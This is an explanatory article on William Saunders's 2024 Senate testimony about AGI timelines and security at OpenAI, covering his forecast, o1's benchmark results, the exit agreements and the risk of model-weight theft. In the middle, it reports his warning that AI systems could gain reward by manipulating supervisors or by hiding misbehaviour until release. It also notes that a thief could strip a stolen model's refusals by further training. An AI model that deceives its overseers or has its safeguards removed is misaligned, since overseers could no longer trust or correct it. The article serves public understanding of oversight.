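# William Saunders's 2024 Senate testimony on AGI and security at OpenAI

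## Who is William Saunders, and what did he tell the Senate?

William Saunders is an AI researcher who spent three years at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and resigned in February 2024. On 17 September 2024, he testified under oath to the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He told the senators that someone could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in as little as three years. He used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Until he left, his job had been to help OpenAI prepare for such systems. He also told the senators that for long periods he, or hundreds of his colleagues, could have stolen OpenAI's most advanced models.

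### Three years at OpenAI

Saunders joined OpenAI's Alignment team in 2021. He writes on his forum profile, under the name William_S, that he first worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model whose output people cannot easily check. His group used language models to write critiques of other language models' mistakes. He then moved to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and refined an idea of Nick Cammarata's into a method in which one language model writes explanations of another's features (roughly, its internal patterns). By the end he managed four people, who released an open-source interpretability tool called "transformer debugger".

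His team became the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 and assigned to find ways to control AI systems smarter than their supervisors. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never got anything close to that and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 5% a year, or next to nothing until the fourth year. The sources spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but the sources agreed on the shortfall and differed only about when the trouble had started.

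In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. According to Quartz, OpenAI said other research groups would absorb the team's work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including OpenAI cofounder John Schulman.

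Saunders had left OpenAI three months before Leike. He explained why in an essay published on 30 August 2024, *Principles for the AGI Race*. In it, he imagines himself as a physicist deciding whether to join the Manhattan Project and when to leave it. He distrusts his own ability to weigh consequences in that position, so he looks for rules that would still be sound if he were wrong or misinformed. His first two rules are to seek the broadest legitimate authority available for a dangerous decision, and to impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.

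He started thinking along these lines while OpenAI was debating its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating how dangerous a model's capabilities are and deciding what safeguards each rating requires. The framework covers cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous AI systems that escape control, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI reserved its top rating, "Critical", for systems that could endanger all of humanity. Saunders writes that the first draft had nothing about whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be Critical. He also writes that a senior executive, whom he does not name, asked in effect whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one.

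He and several others argued that OpenAI should commit not to release models rated High or Critical unless it first reduced the risk. OpenAI made that commitment, and he gives the company credit for it. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, still had the final decision on whether a model was safe enough. A Safety Advisory Group would advise him, but he could overrule it, and nobody had decided how much say, if any, outsiders would have.

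In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Afterwards, Saunders trusted neither the old board's ability to govern nor the management's good faith. He had made his own proposals to people in power and felt that they ignored him. He resigned on 15 February 2024.

### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Saunders writes that he had planned to leave more or less quietly, but changed his mind because of the non-disparagement agreement OpenAI gave every departing employee. It required them to promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign would lose their equity, including shares they had already earned, and anyone who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Saunders saw a direct link to the Preparedness Framework, because if a member of the Safety Advisory Group objected to a release, OpenAI could fire that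 person and then use their equity, which was worth millions of dollars for some employees, to stop them from telling the public or the government why.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, she wrote that they bound people for life. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published leaked documents. Business Insider reported that one of them showed Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity in April 2023. Piper found the clawback language in those papers. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. Gizmodo added that some employees had only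 a week to choose between signing the agreement and giving up their shares.

OpenAI backed down in stages. Before the end of May it was releasing most former employees from the agreements. U.S. senators then wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024, pressing him on the company's safety and employment practices. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered about a week later. According to NDTV, he pledged that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Kwon also said that OpenAI stood by its 20% promise, which it had first made for a team that no longer existed and which he now described as computing power for "safety-related research" in general.

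In June, between the leak and the senators' letter, Saunders and others had published an open letter under the title "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence* (2024) introduced him as one of its writers. The signatories reasoned that AI companies know much more about their systems' risks than they have to disclose, that confidentiality agreements silence the people best placed to speak, and that ordinary whistleblower law is little help because it covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks in question break no law. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

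1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through an employee's vested pay.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert body.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

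The fourth went furthest, but the signatories added that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind, and complains that the letter offered few specifics. Three months later, Saunders attached the letter to his Senate testimony, in which he gave specifics.

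### The hearing and the statement

The hearing, "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", took place in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it and swore in the four witnesses. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member. In an announcement carried by Publicnow (2024), the two senators called it their subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) page lists three witnesses besides Saunders. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until the crisis of November 2023. Margaret Mitchell had researched AI ethics at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta.

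Saunders's statement exists in two nearly identical versions. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) is the text he submitted, and *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), published the day after he spoke, records what he said. The statement takes only a few minutes to read aloud, and it doesn't distinguish between what Saunders saw, what he expected, and what he believed.

Saunders opened with the publicly known fact that companies such as OpenAI are trying to build AGI and are raising billions of dollars to do it. He interpreted the definition in OpenAI's charter to mean that AGI systems could act by themselves over long periods and do most of the jobs people do. That is a demanding standard, and his forecast should be judged by it. In later testimony to the Senate, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it more loosely as a system that can tackle increasingly complex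 problems at human level in many fields.

Saunders then told the Senate that AGI was plausible within three years, though "significant gaps" remained. He pointed to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, and to its jump to a gold-medal result in a computing competition he had trained for as a teenager. He had left OpenAI seven months before o1 came out, so he presumably knew little about it beyond the company's announcement. That also applies to his statement that o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. His wider warnings, about upheaval in employment, autonomous cyberattacks and novel biological weapons, were forecasts about systems that did not yet exist.

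Saunders said that OpenAI had pioneered parts of AI testing but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" (in the room he said "speed of deployment"). He thought there was a real risk that it would miss dangerous capabilities in future models. The statement gives no example. Under questioning, he said that the company would start promising customers a release date, and people would only then settle how much safety work could fit in before it, subject to office politics. Toner gave concrete examples. She said that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board that it and OpenAI had set up together. She also cited concerns inside OpenAI about the hurried launch of GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI had already denied cutting corners on GPT-4o, saying that it took "no shortcuts in our safety process".

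Saunders's claim about theft is the most clearly first-hand part of his statement. He said that while he worked at OpenAI, there were long periods when vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of others bypass access controls (the technical rules that decide which employees can reach which systems) and steal the company's best models, including GPT-4. He called these others "engineers" in his written statement but "employees", a wider group, when he spoke. No senator asked him about the claim.

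He then described the problem he had worked on himself. Developers train current systems by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing, and a capable enough system could earn that reward by manipulating its supervisors or by hiding its misbehaviour until after release. He said nobody knows how to prevent this in AGI, which is a judgement about the state of the science, but he was speaking from experience when he said the Superalignment team "had to figure it out as we went along". He also said that the team's leaders had resigned after struggling for resources. They resigned after he did, but Leike had been his manager, and Kahn's sources gave the same account.

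"OpenAI will say that they are improving," he continued, but he doubted that they would be ready in time. This is opinion, and it depends heavily on the forecast, because it is much easier to believe that the company will be ready in fifteen years than in three. When Blumenthal read a similar warning from Leike, Saunders explained what he thought the company was unready for. It would have to secure a dangerous model against theft before anyone knew what the model could do. It would then have to offer the model to the public even though users could still talk any existing system out of its restrictions. After that, it would have to handle models smarter than the people supervising them.

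Saunders blamed the whole industry's incentives, which he described as favouring "rapid development" in his written testimony and "rapid deployment" in the transcript. He asked for whistleblower protection, third-party testing and an independent oversight body. He ended by saying he had resigned because he lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. In his written testimony he called for "the public and the scientific community" to share in such decisions, but when he spoke he mentioned only the public.

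### Reception

The senators were friendly. Hawley remarked that the executives who had testified before had a financial stake in their optimistic predictions, and that these witnesses did not have "quite the vested interest". OpenAI's exit agreements partly support his point, since until May 2024 former employees who criticised the company stood to lose by doing so. Blumenthal said that AGI was "very far from science fiction" and that the lesson of social media was "don't trust big tech." The friendly hearing was a weak test of Saunders's testimony, since Blumenthal was the only senator who questioned him and most of the questions invited him to expand.

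Much of the press coverage focused on the forecast. The Decoder used it as a headline, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, and TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* also opened with human-level AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) quoted the security claim first. A commentary in TIME used both, calling on Washington to take AGI seriously and describing OpenAI's security as "absolutely unacceptable" for a company on the path to it. It also listed Saunders among those who "think it may be in as little as three years", which is fair but omits the gaps he had mentioned. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by a member of the audience, left out the date and focused on whistleblowers, public expertise and independent oversight.

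The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, placed Toner and Saunders in the AI safety camp, which worries about losing control of very capable systems, and Mitchell and Harris in the AI ethics camp, which deals with bias, deepfakes and other present harms. The two camps often accuse each other of wasting time on the wrong problem, but he noted that at this hearing they agreed that AI needs regulation, that it is unwise to let companies regulate themselves, and that whistleblowers need protection.

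The witnesses agreed on policy but not on AGI. At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence in a machine would mean, and that pursuing AGI might itself be a mistake. Harris thought, and Blumenthal agreed, that the date hardly mattered because people worried about extinction and people worried about deepfakes wanted much the same laws.

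OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly to Saunders's testimony. But in the week of the hearing, the company introduced a Safety and Security Committee led by Zico Kolter, which The Decoder said had far-reaching powers over model releases.

Saunders continued to oppose his former employer. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) named him among twelve former employees behind a brief in Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's plan to give up its nonprofit structure. Fortune (2025) reported that his co-signatory Todor Markov, in a declaration filed with the brief, accused Altman of lying directly to employees. The judge declined to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before the court. The dispute over speaking out continues. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees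 question the company's commitment to safety* that three recently fired workers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

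## What did "as little as three years" mean, and how has the forecast held up?

Saunders gave the Senate two separate forecasts. In his statement, he called AGI within three years "plausible" but gave no probability. In his answer to Blumenthal's closing question, he put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" at 10% or more over roughly three years, according to Hendrix's transcript. He added that it would probably take longer than three years, in which case it would take five or ten.

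The arrival of AGI and the arrival of catastrophically dangerous AI are different events. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of jobs, but a system that could talk a novice through making a pathogen would be catastrophically dangerous even if it couldn't do an accountant's work. AGI might also be controllable. Häggström quoted the 10% remark a few days later and inserted a gloss that makes it about timelines to AGI. Saunders's words are about danger, though Häggström's reading is natural because Blumenthal had asked about human-level AI.

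Even on Häggström's reading, the forecast is modest. "At least 10%" and "probably longer" together imply a chance of between 10% and 50% that AGI arrives within three years. Saunders thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027, so it is wrong to say he predicted it by then.

Counted from the hearing, the three years end on 17 September 2027. But Saunders gave the 10% figure as a reason he had stopped feeling comfortable at OpenAI, and he resigned on 15 February 2024. Counted from his resignation, they end in February 2027. He didn't say when he had formed the view, so the date could be earlier still.

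### The olympiad medal

Saunders's evidence for rapid progress was a single model, o1. He said it had gone from failing to qualify for the contest he had trained for at school to winning a gold medal in it. He didn't name the contest, but his description fits the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where school students write programs to solve six problems worth up to 100 points each. According to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), contestants get at most 50 submissions per problem. About half of them win a medal, and roughly the top twelfth win gold.

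OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives two main scores for the 2024 olympiad. A version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further on programming, later called o1-ioi, earned both. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), confirms the scores, puts the gold threshold at about 360 points out of 600, and adds a result for o1's successor, o3.

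| System | Submissions per problem | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, submissions picked at random | 50 | 156 (average) | No medal |
| o1-ioi, submissions picked by a selection procedure | 50 | 213 | 49th percentile |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 | Just above the gold threshold |
| o3, tested after the contest | 50 | 395.64 | Above the gold threshold |

So the gold-level score needed 200 times as many submissions as a human contestant gets. Under the real rules o1-ioi narrowly missed a bronze.

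With a limit of 10,000 submissions, the system could submit every program it wrote and let the contest's judge find the right answer. With a limit of 50, it had to select its best programs, which it could do only with a procedure that OpenAI's researchers had designed. The procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted from the top. This scored nearly 60 points more than random selection but was still about 150 points short of gold.

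The model OpenAI released that week was o1-preview, not o1-ioi. In simulated contests from the programming site Codeforces, o1-preview did better than 62% of human competitors, while o1-ioi did better than 93%. OpenAI gave no olympiad score for its earlier model GPT-4o, but that model's 11th-percentile result on Codeforces makes the phrase "failing to qualify" believable.

Saunders's sentence was misleading about September 2024 because he left out the condition that made it true, but it was a good indication of where things were going. Within five months, o3 had beaten the gold threshold under the 50-submission limit. OpenAI's researchers dropped the elaborate selection procedure and submitted the 50 attempts on which o3 had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check its answers by writing a slow, simple program for the same problem and comparing the results.

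OpenAI reached gold level at the 2025 olympiad under the human time limit and submission cap, using general-purpose models that it had not trained for the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*. By that October, researchers outside OpenAI had reached gold level on the same problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*). About a year earlier, o1 could not reach gold under fair rules. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports another gold-level score, 439.28, from March 2026.

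It is harder to say what this implies about AGI. Olympiad problems are short and a computer can mark them, unlike the work in most jobs. The system card for o1, the safety report that OpenAI (2024) published alongside the model, gives a better idea of the "significant gaps" that Saunders mentioned without naming. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, had given o1-preview multi-step tasks to carry out by itself. The model did no better than the best one already available to the public, and with basic software around it, it struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. METR thought many of these failures were fixable and would not put an upper limit on what o1 could do. But o1 was not a large advance in acting alone over long periods, which is the part of OpenAI's definition of AGI that Saunders had stressed.

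### The biology claim

Saunders's sentence about biological weapons closely follows the same system card. OpenAI had found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. Saunders kept the qualifiers about experts, planning and a known threat, but left out that OpenAI rated the risk "medium", the second of four levels, and called it limited because such experts already know a great deal. He also left out OpenAI's judgment that the models did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because that takes laboratory skills that a model cannot replace.

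Saunders's phrase "first system" is accurate for OpenAI's own models on OpenAI's own scale, on which GPT-4o had been rated "low", but this doesn't establish whether it is true of other companies' models. His phrase "steps towards" is also fair, because OpenAI wrote that the capability might be a leading indicator of future developments. Still, a senator who heard only the testimony could have come away more alarmed than the system card warranted.

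The system card may also have been too reassuring. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) points out that a finding about trained experts doesn't show whether o1-preview could help a novice, and questions how clearly OpenAI's tests had answered that.

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reports that in July 2025, ten months after the hearing, OpenAI began treating a new product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology and chemistry because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Saunders had told Blumenthal that OpenAI was not ready for models that could help novices. The rating was a precaution, and it doesn't prove that the product could have given a novice that much help. But it bears directly on the 10% remark, because a model that might give a novice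 real help with a biological weapon is at least a candidate for "something that could be catastrophically dangerous". Saunders never said what would count, so this is a matter of judgement.

### Scoring a 10% forecast

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by some date and another gives it 1%. If AGI arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 0.10 / 0.01, or 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1 to 1, because the second gave that outcome a 99% chance and the first gave it 90%.

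Someone who initially trusted the two forecasters equally would put 91% of their trust in the first after an arrival and 48% after a miss. About 24 independent misses would cancel out one arrival.

If September 2027 passes without AGI, that will therefore barely count against Saunders, though it would count heavily, by almost 10 to 1, against a forecaster who had said 90%. Because waiting is a poor way to check a forecast like his, the evidence he gave for it deserves more attention than the date.

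Saunders's case for preparing holds even if AGI is unlikely. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth taking when p × L is greater than C. At 10%, the loss has to be more than ten times the cost, and at 1%, more than a hundred times. The two forecasters would therefore disagree only about precautions where the loss is between ten and a hundred times the cost. A government contact point for whistleblowers costs so little compared with a catastrophe that both would find it worthwhile. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the precaution works. If a law cut the chance of disaster by only a twentieth, it would be worth passing only if it cost less than a twentieth of p × L.

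Saunders made a similar argument without the arithmetic. He told Blumenthal that "the stuff is coming down the road", whether the danger was three, five or ten years away, and that the country should work out its rules beforehand.

### The witnesses' doubts

Mitchell objected to the goal of building human-like AI. She told Blumenthal that she could make sense of a system that does well on many tasks that matter to people, but that it was a mistake to group those tasks together and call the result human-like. She preferred that developers name the tasks and build a model for each, because people could then test each one rigorously and keep it within its domain.

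OpenAI's definition partly avoids this problem because it is based on what work a system can do, not how intelligent it is. But people still have to decide which work is economically valuable and what counts as outperforming humans at it, and there is no agreed way to do that. Her objection has less force against the 10% remark, which doesn't mention human-level ability. The best evidence in Saunders's statement, one result on programming and one on biology, was of the kind she recommended.

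Harris thought the date might not matter much to the senators. He described attending conferences held by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, with many computer scientists who had devoted their careers to preventing AI from eliminating humanity. As a sociologist, he couldn't decide whether they were right. But he agreed with them on almost all policy questions, because they all wanted liability, licensing, registration and ways of tracing AI-made content.

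That argument is good for deciding which laws to pass but weaker for deciding how soon to pass them and how strict to make them. When Hawley asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough on safety, she said it depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong. For both Toner and Saunders, who doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time, how serious the problem is depends on when AGI arrives, even if the remedies stay the same.

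Insiders' forecasts may also be biased by who joins and who leaves. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company trying to build it, and those who also find the prospect frightening are more likely to quit and testify. Saunders said that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar odds, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because colleagues who have heard the same arguments don't form their views independently.

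Toner's account suggests that insiders' views varied more than that. She said that many people at the top companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some believed it could be as close as one to three. Saunders's "as little as three years" matches the minority's estimate, while his "five years or 10 years" is closer to that of the rest. Toner herself said she did not know how much time there was to prepare.

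Insiders' forecasts have since held up better than those of their critics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the main group to err towards optimism, though only slightly. Things they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd has a stake in the subject, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he judged his own forecasts too slow as well.

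Stretching Saunders's three years by the same factor would give a range of three to nine years. This is a rough use of a rule drawn from short-range predictions, but the result is close to the range he gave Blumenthal.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The most aggressive current forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all say they now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they roughly mean that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

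That second milestone is stricter than OpenAI's definition of AGI, at least for desk work, and its deadline falls only three and a half months after Saunders's. The group's odds are several times his 10%.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. From this, they calculate that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. Of the several projections they tried, a straight-line extrapolation of recent progress reaches the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and an exponential fitted to staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

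There are reasons for caution. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The group behind the update published it in a hurry, warned of possible errors, and could not firmly explain why its earlier model had been so far off. Its members also change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo also once worked at OpenAI, so he is not a fully independent check on Saunders.

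Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, expects AGI a little later. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in October he put it two to three years away, in late 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes training one on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. His co-founder Shane Legg said in November that "Minimal AGI", which its name suggests is a lower standard, had a better than even chance of arriving before 2028. Both men have spent their careers trying to build AGI, so the worry about self-selection fully applies to them.

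The slowest forecasts in the range come from the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster gives this an 80% chance of happening this century and, if it does, a midpoint date of 2047. The median expert's date is slightly later.

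Part of the twenty-year gap comes from the word "every", since one profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by a decade, whereas OpenAI's definition requires only "most" valuable work. Part of it is real disagreement. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate, and Todd found that superforecasters had been furthest behind. On software, though, the median superforecaster gave an earlier date than the median expert, 2028 rather than 2030, for when AI would complete tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, with 80% success.

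None of these forecasters is predicting exactly what Saunders predicted, so Mitchell's complaint about the target matters in practice. By September 2027, AI could be doing nearly all the research at one company but only a small share of the work outside it. The AI Futures Project would then have been right about its superhuman researcher, but AGI as Saunders defined it for the Senate would not yet exist.

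## Could OpenAI staff have stolen its most advanced models?

OpenAI staff probably could have stolen its most advanced models, but the evidence comes from one witness. Saunders made the claim under oath and OpenAI is not known to have denied it, but no one has independently confirmed the vulnerabilities he described. OpenAI has had several security failures since, but most of them are unrelated to his claim.

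Saunders said the vulnerabilities "would have allowed" him or hundreds of others to steal models, but he didn't allege that anyone had. He gave no dates or technical detail, which is understandable because a public description might have helped a thief. But he also didn't say whether anyone had tested the vulnerabilities, or whether OpenAI would have noticed a theft in progress.

Saunders mentioned GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, and he resigned in February 2024, so at least part of what he described must fall within those 18 months. He also spoke of "hundreds" of people. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so even 200 people would have been about a quarter of the company, far more than the few administrators who need deep access to do their jobs. Saunders was not a security engineer, but he had probably dealt with the access rules for years as a user, through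 his interpretability research.

### What a thief would get

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they are stored in computer files. A developer pays for enormous amounts of computation to find them. Someone who copies the files avoids that cost and can run the model without the developer. The thief would still need chips and engineers, so the weights are worth more to a government or a rival company than to a lone employee, who would have to find a buyer.

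OpenAI can monitor how people use ChatGPT and close their accounts, but it could not monitor or cut off someone running a stolen model on their own machines. The stolen model would still refuse the requests OpenAI trained it to refuse, but anyone with the weights could remove those refusals with further training.

OpenAI tests the safety of its models on the assumption that nobody will steal them. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked companies whether they had tested their latest model before release by training a version to excel at dangerous tasks. OpenAI said it hadn't, but that it had tested versions that don't refuse requests, which it considered appropriate for a model whose weights it doesn't release. This is reasonable while OpenAI keeps the weights to itself, but someone who stole them could train the model for dangerous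 tasks, and OpenAI hadn't tested what it could do after that training.

OpenAI couldn't undo a theft either. It told the institute that it can roll back a model worldwide, and that it had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering, but it can't roll back a stolen copy on someone else's computer. In Hendrix's transcript, Harris says of models whose weights a company publishes that "you never get them back", and the same is true of stolen models.

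In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. The leak apparently came from someone with legitimate access, the kind of person Saunders was talking about. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta about it that June.

The damage from a theft also depends on how old the model is. In early 2023, GPT-4's weights would have given a rival one of the best models in the world. By August 2025, OpenAI was giving away the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and a copy of GPT-4 would have been worth much less. Saunders's claim now matters mainly as evidence of how carefully OpenAI would protect later, more dangerous models.

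### "Research velocity"

Saunders attributed the weakness to an OpenAI goal called maintaining "research velocity", which he described when Blumenthal asked whether AI companies reward employees for safety or for racing to market. He said the company was reluctant to adopt security measures that gave researchers extra work or slowed them down.

Under tighter security, a researcher might have to request access to each model, wait for a second person to approve it, and work on machines that can't reach the internet. Researchers would notice the inconvenience every day, but they wouldn't see the thefts it prevented. Mitchell told the senators that people who work on safety struggle to get promoted because they can't prove they prevented anything. Harris recalled someone at Facebook who avoided such teams for that reason.

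Saunders thought OpenAI had the trade-off wrong even if its only goal was to stay ahead. When Blumenthal asked about competition with other countries, he said, "I don't think you can have a lead without being really careful about security." He worried that a foreign government would steal a cutting-edge system before anyone understood that it was dangerous. Both countries would then have it, and each would fear the other using it.

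Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a company is 12 months ahead of its rivals, a theft would wipe out that lead, and good security would prevent the theft but set the company back a month. If p is the chance of theft without the security, the company's expected lead is 12 × (1 − p) months without it and 11 months with it. The security is worth having if p is above 1/12, or about 8%. If it only halves the chance of theft, p has to be above about 15%.

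The thresholds rise if a theft would erase only part of the company's lead, which is likely because the thief would get one model but not the company's staff, chips or next model. But these thresholds consider only the company's position against its rivals. Including the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else, which was Saunders's main concern, would lower them.

### Other evidence from the same period

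In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

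The date fits the period Saunders described, and the report shows that OpenAI's security had weaknesses. But an outsider reading messages is very different from an employee copying model weights, so the report only weakly supports his claim.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He says the memo was a major reason, but the company denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal and disputes his description of its security.

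He had raised the same general problem inside OpenAI before Saunders testified, whatever the reason for his dismissal. But the two men had worked on the same team, so their views may not be independent. Public accounts of the memo also don't include the claim that hundreds of employees could have taken the models.

Leike's resignation statement, which Blumenthal read out at the hearing, is vaguer. Leike listed security and confidentiality among the subjects he thought deserved much more of OpenAI's effort, but he didn't mention theft specifically. He knew the company well, though he had since joined Anthropic, a competitor.

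In a July 2024 letter to Altman, Brian Schatz and four other U.S. senators had asked what OpenAI did to stop malicious actors or foreign adversaries from stealing a model, and whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity. The senators relied on press reports, including the one about the 2023 intrusion, so their letter isn't separate evidence.

According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that its employees had ways to raise safety concerns and that a new safety and security committee was reviewing its processes. NDTV's article does not mention protection against theft.

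This evidence makes it easier to believe that security was a low priority at OpenAI in 2023, but it doesn't establish that hundreds of people could have accessed the model weights. Saunders is still the only witness who has said so publicly.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 paper from the American research organisation RAND, provides a scale for judging this kind of claim. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company's defences could probably stop.

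| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

If Saunders was right, OpenAI was below SL3 for long periods, because ordinary employees could have got past its controls. He also told the senators that foreign adversaries would want to steal AGI. Stopping a determined state would take SL4 or SL5, so by his account OpenAI was at least two levels short during those periods.

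RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to the weights. Both would directly address the problem Saunders described. RAND also thought that defending weights against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years, so OpenAI was not alone in falling short of that level of security.

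RAND did not grade individual companies. Outsiders can't easily do it either, because a careful company keeps the necessary details secret.

### OpenAI's side

OpenAI described its defences in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published in June 2024, before Saunders testified. The company said it gave employees only the access they needed and required more than one person to approve sensitive requests. It also said it kept the storage holding model weights off the public internet, limited which internet addresses its research systems could contact, and hired outside teams to attack its defences.

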